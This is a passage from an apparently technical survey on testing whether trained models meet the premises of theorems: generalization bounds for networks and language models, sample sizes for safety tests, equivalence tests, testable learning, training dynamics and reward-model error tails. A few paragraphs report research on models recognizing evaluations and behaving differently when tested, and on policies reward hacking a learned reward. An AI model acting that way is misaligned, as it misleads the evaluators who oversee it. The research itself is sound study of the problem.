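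A narrower question about the same policy can have a more useful answer. If an action had probability q before training and has probability p now, then

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ D,

because sorting all the actions into two groups can't increase the divergence. The last column solves this for an action that originally had a probability of one in a billion.

| Divergence | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Highest new probability of the rare action |
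|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.93 | 11% |
| 10 | 2.24 | 0.99998 | 52% |

At 1 nat, going through total variation would give a limit of 71% for this action, while the direct calculation gives 5.9%. At 10 nats, even the direct calculation gives an alarmingly high limit, but it still rules out some values.

The first row matters for language models, which write text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. If 10 nats is the total over a 500-token response, the average is 0.02 nats per token, and the average change in the next-token probabilities is at most 0.10. That limit is informative about individual tokens, but the changes can still add up to a completely different response.

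Using Pinsker's inequality inside a proof can also make a bound looser than necessary. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on a sample, and a theorem limits the divergence between its observed and true error rates to 0.01. Solving the two-outcome formula exactly bounds the true error rate at 1%, but Pinsker's inequality bounds it at 7.1%. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the exact formula is never worse than its simplifications and that a computer can solve it numerically.

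### Networks that can memorize anything

The field has dealt with vacuous bounds longest in *generalization bounds*, which limit a trained model's error on new data. The simplest kind, as in the spam example, adds to the training error a penalty that grows with the number of available models. The standard penalty for N models and n training examples is √(ln(20N)/(2n)). A network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2^(32,000,000) possible settings, so with 50,000 training examples the penalty is about 15, and the bound only limits the error rate to about 1,500%.

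Experiments with random labels count against the idea that training only ever uses a small, simple part of this space. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested the networks' real capacity by replacing the labels in image datasets with random ones. Standard networks still fitted the training data easily, while their error on new data was no better than chance. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the networks could represent only simple rules, they would have failed to fit the random labels.

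With ten equally common classes, a network that memorizes random labels has a training error near 0 and a true error near 90%. Any bound on the gap between these errors that depends only on the architecture, the training method and the number of examples must hold for this network too, so it can't be much below 90 percentage points, even for real labels. A tighter bound has to use information about the data or the particular network that training found.

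Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, did this with a *PAC-Bayes* bound. We choose a distribution P over the network's weights before seeing the data, and a distribution Q after training. The network draws new weights from Q for every prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ over the m training examples, the divergence between Q's average error rate in training and its true one is at most

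(KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (m − 1).

For example, with 50,000 examples, no training errors, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of 5,000 nats between Q and P, the true error is at most 9.5%. The formula divides the divergence by the number of examples, so 5,000 nats is tolerable here even though ten was far too large for the policy.

Dziugaite and Roy trained Q to minimize the bound itself. For networks that sorted handwritten digits into two classes, this gave limits of 16% to 22% on the error rate, compared with about 3% from held-out data. The bounds were loose, but they were the first non-vacuous ones for networks with far more parameters than training examples. They apply to the randomized network rather than the one that ordinary training produced.

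### A failure of the method

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter traced some of the remaining slack to a proof technique called uniform convergence. It bounds the largest gap between training error and true error over a whole class of models, so the bound holds for whichever model the learner picks. They shrank the class as far as possible, to the models that training produces, all with a true error of at most some small ε. In their examples, the bound on the gap was still at least 1 − ε.

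Their linear example shows how this can happen. Each input has a part that reveals the label and many coordinates of random noise. A classifier trained on a dataset S learns the part that reveals the label, but also picks up a trace of the noise in S. Reversing the sign of all the noise in S gives another dataset S′, which was just as likely to occur. The classifier trained on S′ is right about almost every new input, but it gets the examples in S wrong because they contain exactly the reverse of the noise it picked up. Uniform convergence has to cover this combination of classifier and dataset, even though nobody would train on S′ and then measure the training error on S.

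Here the true error is tiny, so the slack comes from the method, whereas for the 10-nat policy it came from the problem. Nagarajan and Kolter add that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that Nagarajan and Kolter's result doesn't contradict the classical theorem that learnability requires uniform convergence. That theorem concerns whole learning problems, so a technique can still fail for one algorithm on one distribution.

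### Bounds for language models

A language model's loss is usually the average of −log₂ of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so a bound above that is vacuous.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, published the first bounds below the guessing level. They used compression: if a model fits into C bits, its true loss is at most its training loss plus

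Δ√[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)],

where Δ is the range of possible losses and m is the number of independent samples. The ordinary version of GPT-2 small had a measured loss of 4.35 bits and a bound of 70.76. A version that they trained to be extremely compressible had a bound of 12.12, but it often wrote ungrammatical text.

The samples in that work were whole documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to count tokens instead, even though neighbouring tokens are not independent. This made m so large that models used in practice could have non-vacuous bounds after mild compression.

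| Model | Year of bound | Bound (bits per token) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, ordinary | 2023 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, highly compressible | 2023 | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, weights rounded | 2024 | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 2-bit weights | 2024 | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B, 2-bit weights | 2024 | 6.39 | 14.97 |
| GPT-2 small | 2026 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 2026 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

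LLaMA2-70B predicts text better than the 7B model but has a worse bound. The formula multiplies Δ by the square root, which is about 0.20 for the larger model and 0.06 for the smaller one, given 1.2 trillion tokens and 2 bits per parameter.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, tightened the penalty by using the measured variance of the loss. With typical values, their bound allows a loss about 1.8 nats per token above a training loss of about 2, compared with a loss of about 11 for guessing.

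The last two rows of the table come from *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), which measures complexity by the features active inside a model. They show that a non-vacuous bound can still be barely informative. The GPT-2 bound is only 0.78 bits below guessing, and it rises to a vacuous 20.11 bits if the calibration data shrink from 200,000 to 32,000 samples.

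In July 2026, Zhu, Alur and Kang extended the compression method to models that learn from automatically checked answers (*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*). They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters, then trained a second copy to imitate it using a very small set of adjustable numbers. The bound has to count only the compressed update, since the base model was fixed in advance. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's and 6 to 11 points below the compressed model's measured accuracy. In the first three areas, the penalty for generalizing to new prompts was 7 to 8 points. By their formula, a penalty of that size on 456,285 mathematics problems corresponds to an update of roughly one kilobyte.

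### Held-out data

Two correct bounds on the same network's error can differ enormously. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) reports two bounds for an image classifier with a test error of 5.84%. An older bound, based on the size of the weights, is 3.8 × 10²¹%, while the paper's own bound is 17.36%. The paper's method is to train a simpler substitute model that has a good bound, measure on unlabelled data how often the two models disagree, and add that disagreement rate to the substitute's bound.

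They trained their best substitute on a random part of the training set and tested it on the rest, so this bound is really a test on held-out data. Zhu and colleagues also show that the compression penalty disappears on fresh prompts. With 10,000 fresh prompts and 64 responses to each, the remaining penalty is about 1.5 points at 95% confidence. Bounds from training data help explain why a network generalizes, but setting some data aside is usually better if the only goal is to certify its error rate.

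### Average loss and harmful behaviour

As with reward errors, a low average loss is compatible with rare harm. Suppose a wrong prediction raises the loss by at most 20 bits, and in one context in a million a model confidently writes something dangerous instead of the right continuation. This raises the average loss by at most 0.00002 bits, which is far too small to detect with any bound in the table. Low loss also isn't evidence of harmlessness, because a model can lower its loss by accurately predicting harmful passages in its training text.

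Each bound also covers only particular kinds of new data. The token-level LLaMA2 bounds cover new next tokens for contexts already in the dataset, but not new contexts. Zhu and colleagues' bounds cover new prompts from the training distribution and can fail when users send other kinds of prompts. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) bounds the error of a hate-speech classifier built on a language model. This is closer to a safety question, but it limits mistakes in recognizing hate speech, not how often the language model writes it.

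Zhu and colleagues' theorem can bound the rate of harmful responses directly, because the quantity it bounds need not be the one used in training. Suppose a model with a one-kilobyte update gives one response to each of 456,285 training prompts, and none is harmful. The true rate of harmful responses is then at most about 1.2%, by the same argument as for a spam filter with a perfect record. If the same number of prompts not used in training also produced no harmful responses, the limit would be about 1 in 150,000. Both limits assume that the test recognizes harm reliably and that the model receives the same kind of prompts in deployment.

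### What big-O notation hides

Theorists often state a bound as O(1/√n), meaning at most some constant times 1/√n once n, the number of samples, is large enough. Getting the bound down to 0.1 takes 100 samples if the constant is 1, but 100 million if it is 1,000. Bazinet and colleagues point out that several published bounds for neural networks contain universal constants that nobody can compute, so measured numbers can't be put into those bounds.

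The notation can also hide quantities that change with n. Some bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter examined have the size of the weights in the numerator and √m in the denominator, where m is the number of training examples. The √m alone would make the bounds shrink as m increases, but the weights grew with m in their experiments. For a five-layer network trained on one example at a time, the test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^(0.68). Ten times as much data therefore divided the test error by about 2.7 and multiplied the bounds by almost five.

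A loose bound can still be useful if it rises and falls with the quantity it bounds. Finzi and colleagues split their bound into terms that depend on the number of parameters per token, the variance of the loss and the error from rounding the weights. When developers scale up models and data together in the usual proportion, the first stays constant and the other two shrink, so the bound predicts a smaller generalization gap for larger models. Even a vacuous bound can guide training. Dziugaite and Roy minimized a version of their bound based on Pinsker's inequality, partly because it still has a slope where the exact bound is nearly flat close to 1.

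The trend a bound predicts has to be checked separately for each variable. An older bound for networks of depth d and width h is proportional to dh/√m, where m is the number of examples. For five layers of 1,024 units and 60,000 examples, this is about 21 before constants, so the bound is vacuous. With ten times as much data it falls by a factor of 3.2, close to the observed 2.7. But it doubles when the width doubles, while in practice wider networks often make fewer errors. A designer could use the bound as a rough guide to the value of more data, but not to choose the size of the network.

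## Designing a test of whether a trained model meets a premise

To put a measured number into a bound, someone has to test a trained model, and the proof determines what the test must measure. Suppose a model has learned to copy a person on tasks of T = 100 steps. The earlier bound from the performance difference lemma limits its total extra cost to uTe, where u is the most that one mistake can add if the person takes over straight afterwards, and e is the model's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. Take u = 2, and suppose we need the extra cost to stay below 1. Designing the test takes four steps:

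1. Identify the quantity that the proof uses. Here it is the error rate in situations the model reaches, not in those the person visited during the demonstrations.
2. Find a measurable stand-in and justify it. Asking the person about every step is expensive, so a tester might have a language model judge the steps. The tester then needs evidence about how many real mistakes the judge misses.
3. Fix in advance the departure at which the theorem stops being informative. An extra cost of 1 corresponds to e = 1/(2 × 100), or 0.5%. Someone who has already measured 0.8% may be tempted to decide that a cost of 1.6 is acceptable.
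4. Measure on the inputs the theorem ranges over. The tester runs the model on new tasks and checks one random step from each run, because mistakes within a run may not be independent.

### What a clean sample can show

If a model fails with probability p, then n independent trials contain no failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1%, that probability drops to 5% at n = 2,995. So if 3,000 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives the *rule of three*, which says that after n trials without an event, the upper limit on the event rate is about 3/n. For the copying model, 598 correct steps are enough to put e below 0.5% at the same confidence level.

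The rule requires independent trials. A hundred responses to each of 30 prompts may look like 3,000 trials, but if the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, there are only 30, and the limit is about 10%. Each trial must also be the unit the conclusion is about, such as a whole task rather than a single step. An agent that fails on 0.1% of steps can fail on 63% of tasks that take 1,000 steps.

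Testing a random sample of prompts cannot establish a premise about all inputs. A model that fails on one prompt in a trillion violates such a premise, but a test of 3,000 random prompts will almost certainly miss the failure.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift our beliefs. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of one public benchmark, favours a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3. A deliberate search for failures can be far more informative. If a search would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single unsuccessful search favours safety by a factor of 9. However, testers rarely know those two percentages.

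Plain sampling is infeasible for failure rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), though large-scale use can make such failures almost certain. One alternative is to estimate the probability of each event in a chain of more common events that leads to a failure. If outputs pass through six levels on the way to a failure, and 10% of those at each level reach the next, the tester can estimate six probabilities near 10% instead of one near 10⁻⁶. This method requires a score that ranks outputs by how close they are to failure.

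Checking the results repeatedly can also invalidate the limit. A tester who restarts the count after every failure will eventually see 3,000 clean trials in a row, whatever the failure rate. At a rate of 0.1%, this takes about 19,000 trials on average.

An *anytime-valid* test allows the tester to check the results after every trial. One such test tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets against the claim that the failure rate is at least 0.1%. The gambler stakes half the money on each trial, and the total is multiplied by 1.0005 after a success and by 0.5005 after a failure. If the claim is true, these bets gain nothing on average, and the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting amount. The tester can therefore reject the claim once the money reaches that level. This takes about 6,000 trials if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 1,400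 more.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version to put an upper limit on the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. On records of real coding agents, this limit was tighter than a standard one that is valid only if the data are examined once.

### Reversing the burden of proof

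Suppose a theorem assumes that a model refuses harmful requests equally often with and without monitoring, and its conclusion can fail if the two rates differ by more than 2 percentage points. An ordinary significance test assumes the rates are equal and checks for evidence of a difference. It may find none simply because the sample was small. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* points out that this absence of evidence for a difference doesn't show that there is no difference.

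An *equivalence test* starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is at least 2 points in one direction or the other. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a standard version that uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction. The tester can claim equivalence only if both tests are significant, which happens when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and 2.

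| Prompts per condition | Refusal rates | 90% interval for the difference | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% and 85% | −2.7 to 12.7 | no difference found | fails |
| 10,000 | 90% and 89.5% | −0.2 to 1.2 | no difference found | passes |
| 100,000 | 90% and 89.5% | 0.3 to 0.7 | difference found | passes |

The ordinary test is misleading in the first and last rows. With 100 prompts, it does not reject the premise, although the difference could be 12 points. With 100,000, it rejects a premise that is close enough to true for the theorem to be useful. Given enough data, an ordinary test will reject almost any exact premise about a trained model.

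The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the data. *Making 'null effects' informative* notes that no procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero without measuring the whole population. It gives a medical example in which researchers use a margin of 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, because patients start to report feeling slightly better at that point. For a theorem, the margin is the breakdown value.

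### Testable learning

The test of the copying model also starts by assuming that the premise fails. If e is above 0.5%, the model gets all 598 random steps right with probability at most 5%. So whatever e is, the model has at most a 5% chance of passing the test and still having an extra cost above 1, provided that u is correct.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, made this kind of guarantee a requirement for learning algorithms, in a framework called *testable learning*. Their main example is a learner that looks for a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of n input numbers with a threshold. The labels may contain errors, and the learner's error rate must be within ε of the best linear classifier's. Fast algorithms exist if the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, in which each number independently follows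 a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A test and a learner form a valid pair if they meet two conditions:

- *Soundness*: for any distribution of data, the test is unlikely to accept when the learner would miss its target.
- *Completeness*: if the inputs really are Gaussian, the test is likely to accept.

Without completeness, a test that rejected everything would qualify.

A direct test cannot establish that a distribution is Gaussian. Suppose a computer picks inputs at random from a stored list of a trillion Gaussian draws. The distribution of these inputs has a total variation distance of 1 from the Gaussian, the maximum, but nobody could detect the difference until inputs began to repeat.

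Checking the classifier on fresh data is not enough either, because the test may need to accept in one case and reject in another with the same error rate. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the classifier's error rate is 25%. If the inputs are Gaussian and no linear classifier has an error rate below 24%, the test should accept. If an almost perfect classifier exists and the learner missed it because the inputs were not Gaussian, the test should reject.

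Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's method works as follows:

1. Reject if any input number is extreme too often. Otherwise, discard the few examples with extreme values.
2. Take every product of up to Δ input numbers, with repeats allowed, and compare its average with the Gaussian value. For example, x₁² should average 1, x₁⁴ should average 3 and x₁x₂ should average 0. Reject if any average is off by more than a tiny tolerance.
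3. If the test accepts, fit a low-degree polynomial to the labels and classify new inputs by comparing its value with a threshold.

If all the averages match, then in every direction few inputs lie far from the centre and few lie in any thin slice. These two properties are enough for low-degree polynomials to approximate every linear classifier well on average, so the fitted polynomial gives a nearly optimal classifier. The learner relies only on these two consequences of a Gaussian distribution, so the inputs need not be exactly Gaussian.

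The test must compare the averages of high powers to detect crowding. For example, take a number that equals 0 with probability 2/3 and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Its first five powers have the same averages as those of a standard Gaussian, and the first difference appears at the sixth power, which averages 9 instead of 15. For ε = 0.1, the paper's formula sets Δ at about 281,000, so the method is far from practical. Later work made the method more efficient, but the exponent of n still grows roughly as 1/ε².

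Some premises are much harder to test than to use. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that for convex sets under the Gaussian distribution, every valid tester-learner pair needs time exponential in n, although ordinary learners are much faster. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme case. If every label is a fair coin toss, learning is trivial because all classifiers are equally good. But a testable learner must also certify that the labels contain no hidden pattern, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no polynomial-time algorithm can do that.

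### Tolerant tests

A test that accepts only when a premise holds exactly has limited use for trained models. If one input in a million takes the value 100, the average of x₁⁴ rises from 3 to about 103, even though the distribution has moved by only about 0.000001 in total variation distance. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first testable learners that accept data with small departures like this.

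*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) extended tolerance to many more distributions. Its test must accept any inputs within a total variation distance τ of the assumed distribution, so the permitted error rises by τ. The algorithm removes suspicious examples and rejects the data if it has to remove more than a fraction τ + ε/2. If it accepts the data, the removed examples add at most τ + ε/2 to the classifier's error, even if the classifier is wrong on all of them.

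The 598-step test of the copying model also often fails models that are good enough. A model with e = 0.1%, one fifth of the allowed maximum, passes only 55% of the time. If the tester checks 3,000 steps and allows up to eight mistakes, this model passes 99.6% of the time, and a model with e = 0.5% still passes less than 5% of the time.

When a test covers a whole distribution, tolerating small deviations can require many more samples. According to *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017), testing whether a distribution over n outcomes is uniform takes on the order of √n samples, but a test that must also accept every distribution close to uniform in total variation takes about n/log n. For a million outcomes, that is roughly 1,000 samples against 72,000, ignoring constant factors. If closeness is measured by chi-squared divergence instead, a tolerant test needs only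 about √n samples.

Testing only the features that the proof uses often takes fewer samples. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) compares distributions only on a limited class of yes-or-no questions. If a proof uses a million such questions, about 3,500 samples are enough to estimate every answer's frequency to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

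Two papers from November 2026 apply the same idea to *property testing*, which checks whether an unknown function has some property. The tester may answer "accept", "reject" or "abstain", and it may abstain only when the data violate its assumption. *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) shows that this protection requires almost no extra queries for some simple logical rules. But for monotone functions, testers that choose their queries in advance need a number of queries exponential in a power of n, up from about √n, even though they only have to detect that the assumption is false.

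The other paper, *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026), shows that an existing result is sensitive to small changes in its Gaussian assumption. Checking from samples whether a linear classifier fits the labels takes about √n samples when the data follow an n-dimensional standard Gaussian. If the variance in some directions may be higher by any fixed percentage, however small, it takes at least on the order of n^(2/3) samples. For n = 1,000,000, this raises the requirement from about 1,000 samples to at least about 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

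### Passing the test without meeting the premise

A model can pass a well-designed test because the stand-in misses violations. If the judge notices only half of the mistakes in the copying model's steps, a measured error rate of 0.4% means a real rate of 0.8%, which is above the limit. Testers can plant known mistakes to see how many the judge catches, though planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones. Li and colleagues show how to combine a cheap judge with a smaller number of correct labels without losing the statistical guarantee.

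A model with a low error rate can also make rare mistakes that have large effects. Suppose the copying model errs on only 0.1% of steps, but each mistake adds 20 to the total cost on average instead of at most 2. The expected extra cost is then 100 × 0.001 × 20 = 2, twice the permitted amount, yet the model still almost always passes the 3,000-step test. The limit on u is also a premise, so it needs its own test.

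Training can break a premise that held beforehand. In the earlier example with 1,000 actions, the learned reward was accurate on average over the data but badly wrong about the action the optimized agent chose. Testers therefore have to repeat the measurement on the final model's behaviour. Goel, Shetty and colleagues study a related problem, in which a classifier receives inputs from a new distribution. One of their methods lets the classifier abstain on individual inputs, and the probability of abstaining exceeds the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions by at most ε.

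Retraining until a model passes makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If developers test 20 independent models that are all exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Lowering each model's chance to 0.25% keeps the chance of any passing below 5%.

Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six language models have internal signals that distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. Given one prompt of each kind, a linear readout ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This does not show that the models act on the information.

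*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. Hua and colleagues showed in 2025 that this is possible by training a model to do it. In 2026, Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models act much the same whether or not they mention being tested, but this finding doesn't cover recognition that the models leave unstated. One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

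Fewer trials are informative if a model can recognize test prompts. If it recognizes 90% of them and always behaves well on those, 3,000 clean trials count as only 300, and the upper limit on its failure rate in deployment rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognizes all of them, the trials put no upper limit on that rate. Prompts taken from real use are probably harder to recognize as tests. Testers with access to a model's internals can also adjust its activations, as Hua and colleagues did to make their model behave during a test as it did with real users.

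## What tests on trained models have found

Tests of five premises on trained models have produced three kinds of result: the premise roughly holds, the premise fails but the conclusion holds for some other reason, or both fail. Many of these tests used small or older models, so their numbers may not apply to current models.

### Step sizes in training

*Gradient descent* trains a network in steps, each of which moves the weights downhill on the loss by the slope times a step size η. The *sharpness* S is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. By a standard theorem, each step reduces the loss if the sharpness stays below 2/η along that step.

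The loss ½Sx² shows where this threshold comes from. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. Just below and just above it, x changes sign at every step, but its size shrinks by 10% per step if S is 190 and grows by 10% per step if S is 210. After 50 steps with S at 210, x is 117 times as large as when it started.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness in networks trained on the whole dataset at every step. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value. The quadratic calculation predicts that the weights should then diverge. Instead, the loss fluctuated over short periods but kept falling over long ones. The same thing happened across many architectures and tasks, including in a small language model.

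Training with steps small enough to satisfy the premise is possible but very slow. For one image classifier, the sharpness climbs from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the steps are tiny, so η would have to be below 0.0009 and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, it took 329 steps. The threshold for that step size is 12.5, about twice the initial sharpness, so a check before training would have found that the premise held, but training then raised the sharpness to the threshold. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size partway through another run, the sharpness immediately started rising again, towards the new threshold.

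A later paper, *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024), explains why the weights do not diverge. In its account, the weights bounce between the walls of a valley. At distance x from the middle, the slope has one part proportional to x and another proportional to x², which pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. As x alternates in sign, the first part averages out, leaving the second to lower the sharpness. Once the sharpness is below 2/η, the bouncing dies down. A squared signal that did not average out also caused the drift in the adaptive controllers of the 1980s, but there it destroyed stability.

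This argument leads to a *central flow*, a differential equation for the smoothed path of the weights. The loss falls steadily along this flow, and the predicted loss curves closely match those of real networks. However, the derivation is informal and covers only training on the whole dataset at every step. People usually train networks on random batches of data, and the sharpness then does not always settle at a fixed value.

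### Measuring what the proof uses

In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) tested training with random batches. They measured the quantities that convergence proofs rely on, because a proof can still work when the assumption behind it is false.

One such assumption is that the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. Proofs for convex losses use only one consequence of convexity: when the slope at each step is multiplied by the displacement from the final weights, the sum of these products is at least as large as the total excess loss over the same steps. If the sum is only K times the total excess loss, for some K between 0 and 1, the proof still works, but the bound grows by a factor of 1/K.

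For an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, K stayed above 0.5, so the bound at most doubled. For the language model BERT, K stayed above 0.1, so the bound grew at most tenfold. For GPT-2, K was negative, which is below the breakdown value of K = 0, so the proof gives no bound. A classifier trained on the larger ImageNet dataset showed a similar lack of convexity.

Tran and colleagues also checked whether, at the end of each step, the loss still slopes downhill in the direction of that step. Standard proofs for non-convex losses predict that it does on average. In almost every deep-learning run it sloped uphill, which means the step had overshot, yet training succeeded. The one exception was GPT-2 trained on the Pile dataset, and there too the loss sloped uphill once the data was shuffled.

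Overshooting alone doesn't show that the sharpness premise has failed. In the quadratic example with ηS = 1.5, a step from x = 1 lands at x = −0.5, where the loss rises in the direction of the step. But the loss has fallen by 75%, and S is still below 2/η. Overshooting is evidence against the step-size assumptions of proofs that need shorter steps than this.

One remedy replaces the smoothness assumption with an identity. If each step's length is multiplied by a random number from an exponential distribution, the expected change in the loss exactly equals the expected slope at the end of the step times the unscaled step. In GPT-2 runs with this modification, the total change in the loss stayed close to the sum of these slope-times-step products.

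### Heavy tails in reward errors

Developers often train a language model to score highly on a learned reward model while penalizing its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that whether this penalty prevents reward hacking can depend on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Errors are *light-tailed* if the probability of an error above t falls at least exponentially fast as t grows, and *heavy-tailed* if it falls more slowly than any exponential.

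The table shows how far a policy can raise the average error with a divergence of only 0.1 nats.

| Distribution of errors | Possible rise in the average |
|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.45 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.52 |
| Above t with probability 1/t² | unlimited |

To see why the last row has no limit, suppose the policy behaves as before 99.64% of the time and otherwise picks a response whose error exceeds a million. Such responses originally had a probability of 10⁻¹², so the divergence is at most 0.0036 × ln(10¹²), or about 0.1. The average error rises by at least 3,600, and a higher cut-off raises it further. If the true value of those responses is no better than average, the learned reward rises sharply but the person gains nothing. However, Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of a response's true value, relaxing the penalty lets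 the true value grow without limit.

They then measured the tails of real reward models, partly by searching for token sequences with extremely high scores. The results were consistent with light tails, so this premise roughly held.

A finite sample cannot show how a tail behaves beyond the sample's largest value. A real reward model also has a highest possible score on texts of limited length, so its errors are never heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The practical question is how large the errors get within the range that training can reach. If we cap the errors in the last row at 1,000, the same method raises the average by only about 7. The reassuring theorem also requires the errors to be independent of true value, as well as light-tailed.

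### Bayesian updating from examples

Language models can learn from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, and some researchers have proposed that this *in-context learning* is approximately Bayesian. If it were, theorems about Bayesian learners would apply to it. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested for the *martingale property*, which every Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. The property holds when the average of the learner's possible next predictions equals its current prediction.

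Suppose a learner considers every bias of a coin equally likely and then sees 7 heads in 10 flips. It gives the next flip an 8/12 chance of heads. Another head would raise this to 9/13 and a tail would lower it to 8/13. The average of these two values, weighted by the chances of a head and a tail (8/12 and 4/12), is again 8/12.

A tester can check this without knowing the learner's prior. The tester has the model generate more data and adds them to the prompt, and the model's predictions should stay the same on average. Falck and colleagues ran such checks on coin flips, normally distributed numbers and a synthetic language task. They found violations, and the models' uncertainty did not always shrink with more data as a Bayesian learner's would. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

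This matters more when someone uses the model to forecast further ahead. If each generated observation shifts the average prediction by at most 0.002, one step matters little, but 100 steps can shift it by as much as 0.2.

Later work found that models' predictions can be close to Bayesian. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, 2025) found that models often start with a poor prior about a coin but then broadly follow Bayes' rule. Chlon and colleagues (*LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization*, 2025) trace the martingale violations to how transformers encode each token's position, which makes predictions depend on the order of the examples. They argue that predictions are close to optimal when averaged over orderings.

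The exact premise therefore fails, but the weaker conclusion that predictions follow the evidence roughly holds, at least in simple tasks. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail also requires a posterior that never drops the true theory, which none of these experiments tested.

### Coherent preferences

Many alignment theorems assume that an agent's choices maximize some utility function. Economists have tested this assumption on shoppers since the 1960s. If someone buys bundle a when they could have afforded bundle b, they reveal that they like a at least as much as b. Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases is consistent with maximizing an increasing utility function exactly when these revealed preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

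*Afriat's efficiency index* measures how badly a list of purchases fails. Suppose a shopper has 10 dollars on each of two days:

| Day | Prices of apples and bread | Purchase | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 and $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $8 |
| 2 | $2 and $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $8 |

On each day, the shopper could have bought the other day's bundle and kept 2 dollars, so the purchases contradict each other. The index is based on counting a purchase as evidence only against bundles that cost at most a fraction e of the budget. It is the largest e that removes every contradiction, which is 0.8 here. Some utility function then assigns each purchase at least as high a value as anything the shopper could have bought for 80% of the money. An index of 0.99 would limit the waste to 1%, so the index measures how far the purchases depart from the premise and bounds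 the waste, instead of only showing whether the premise holds.

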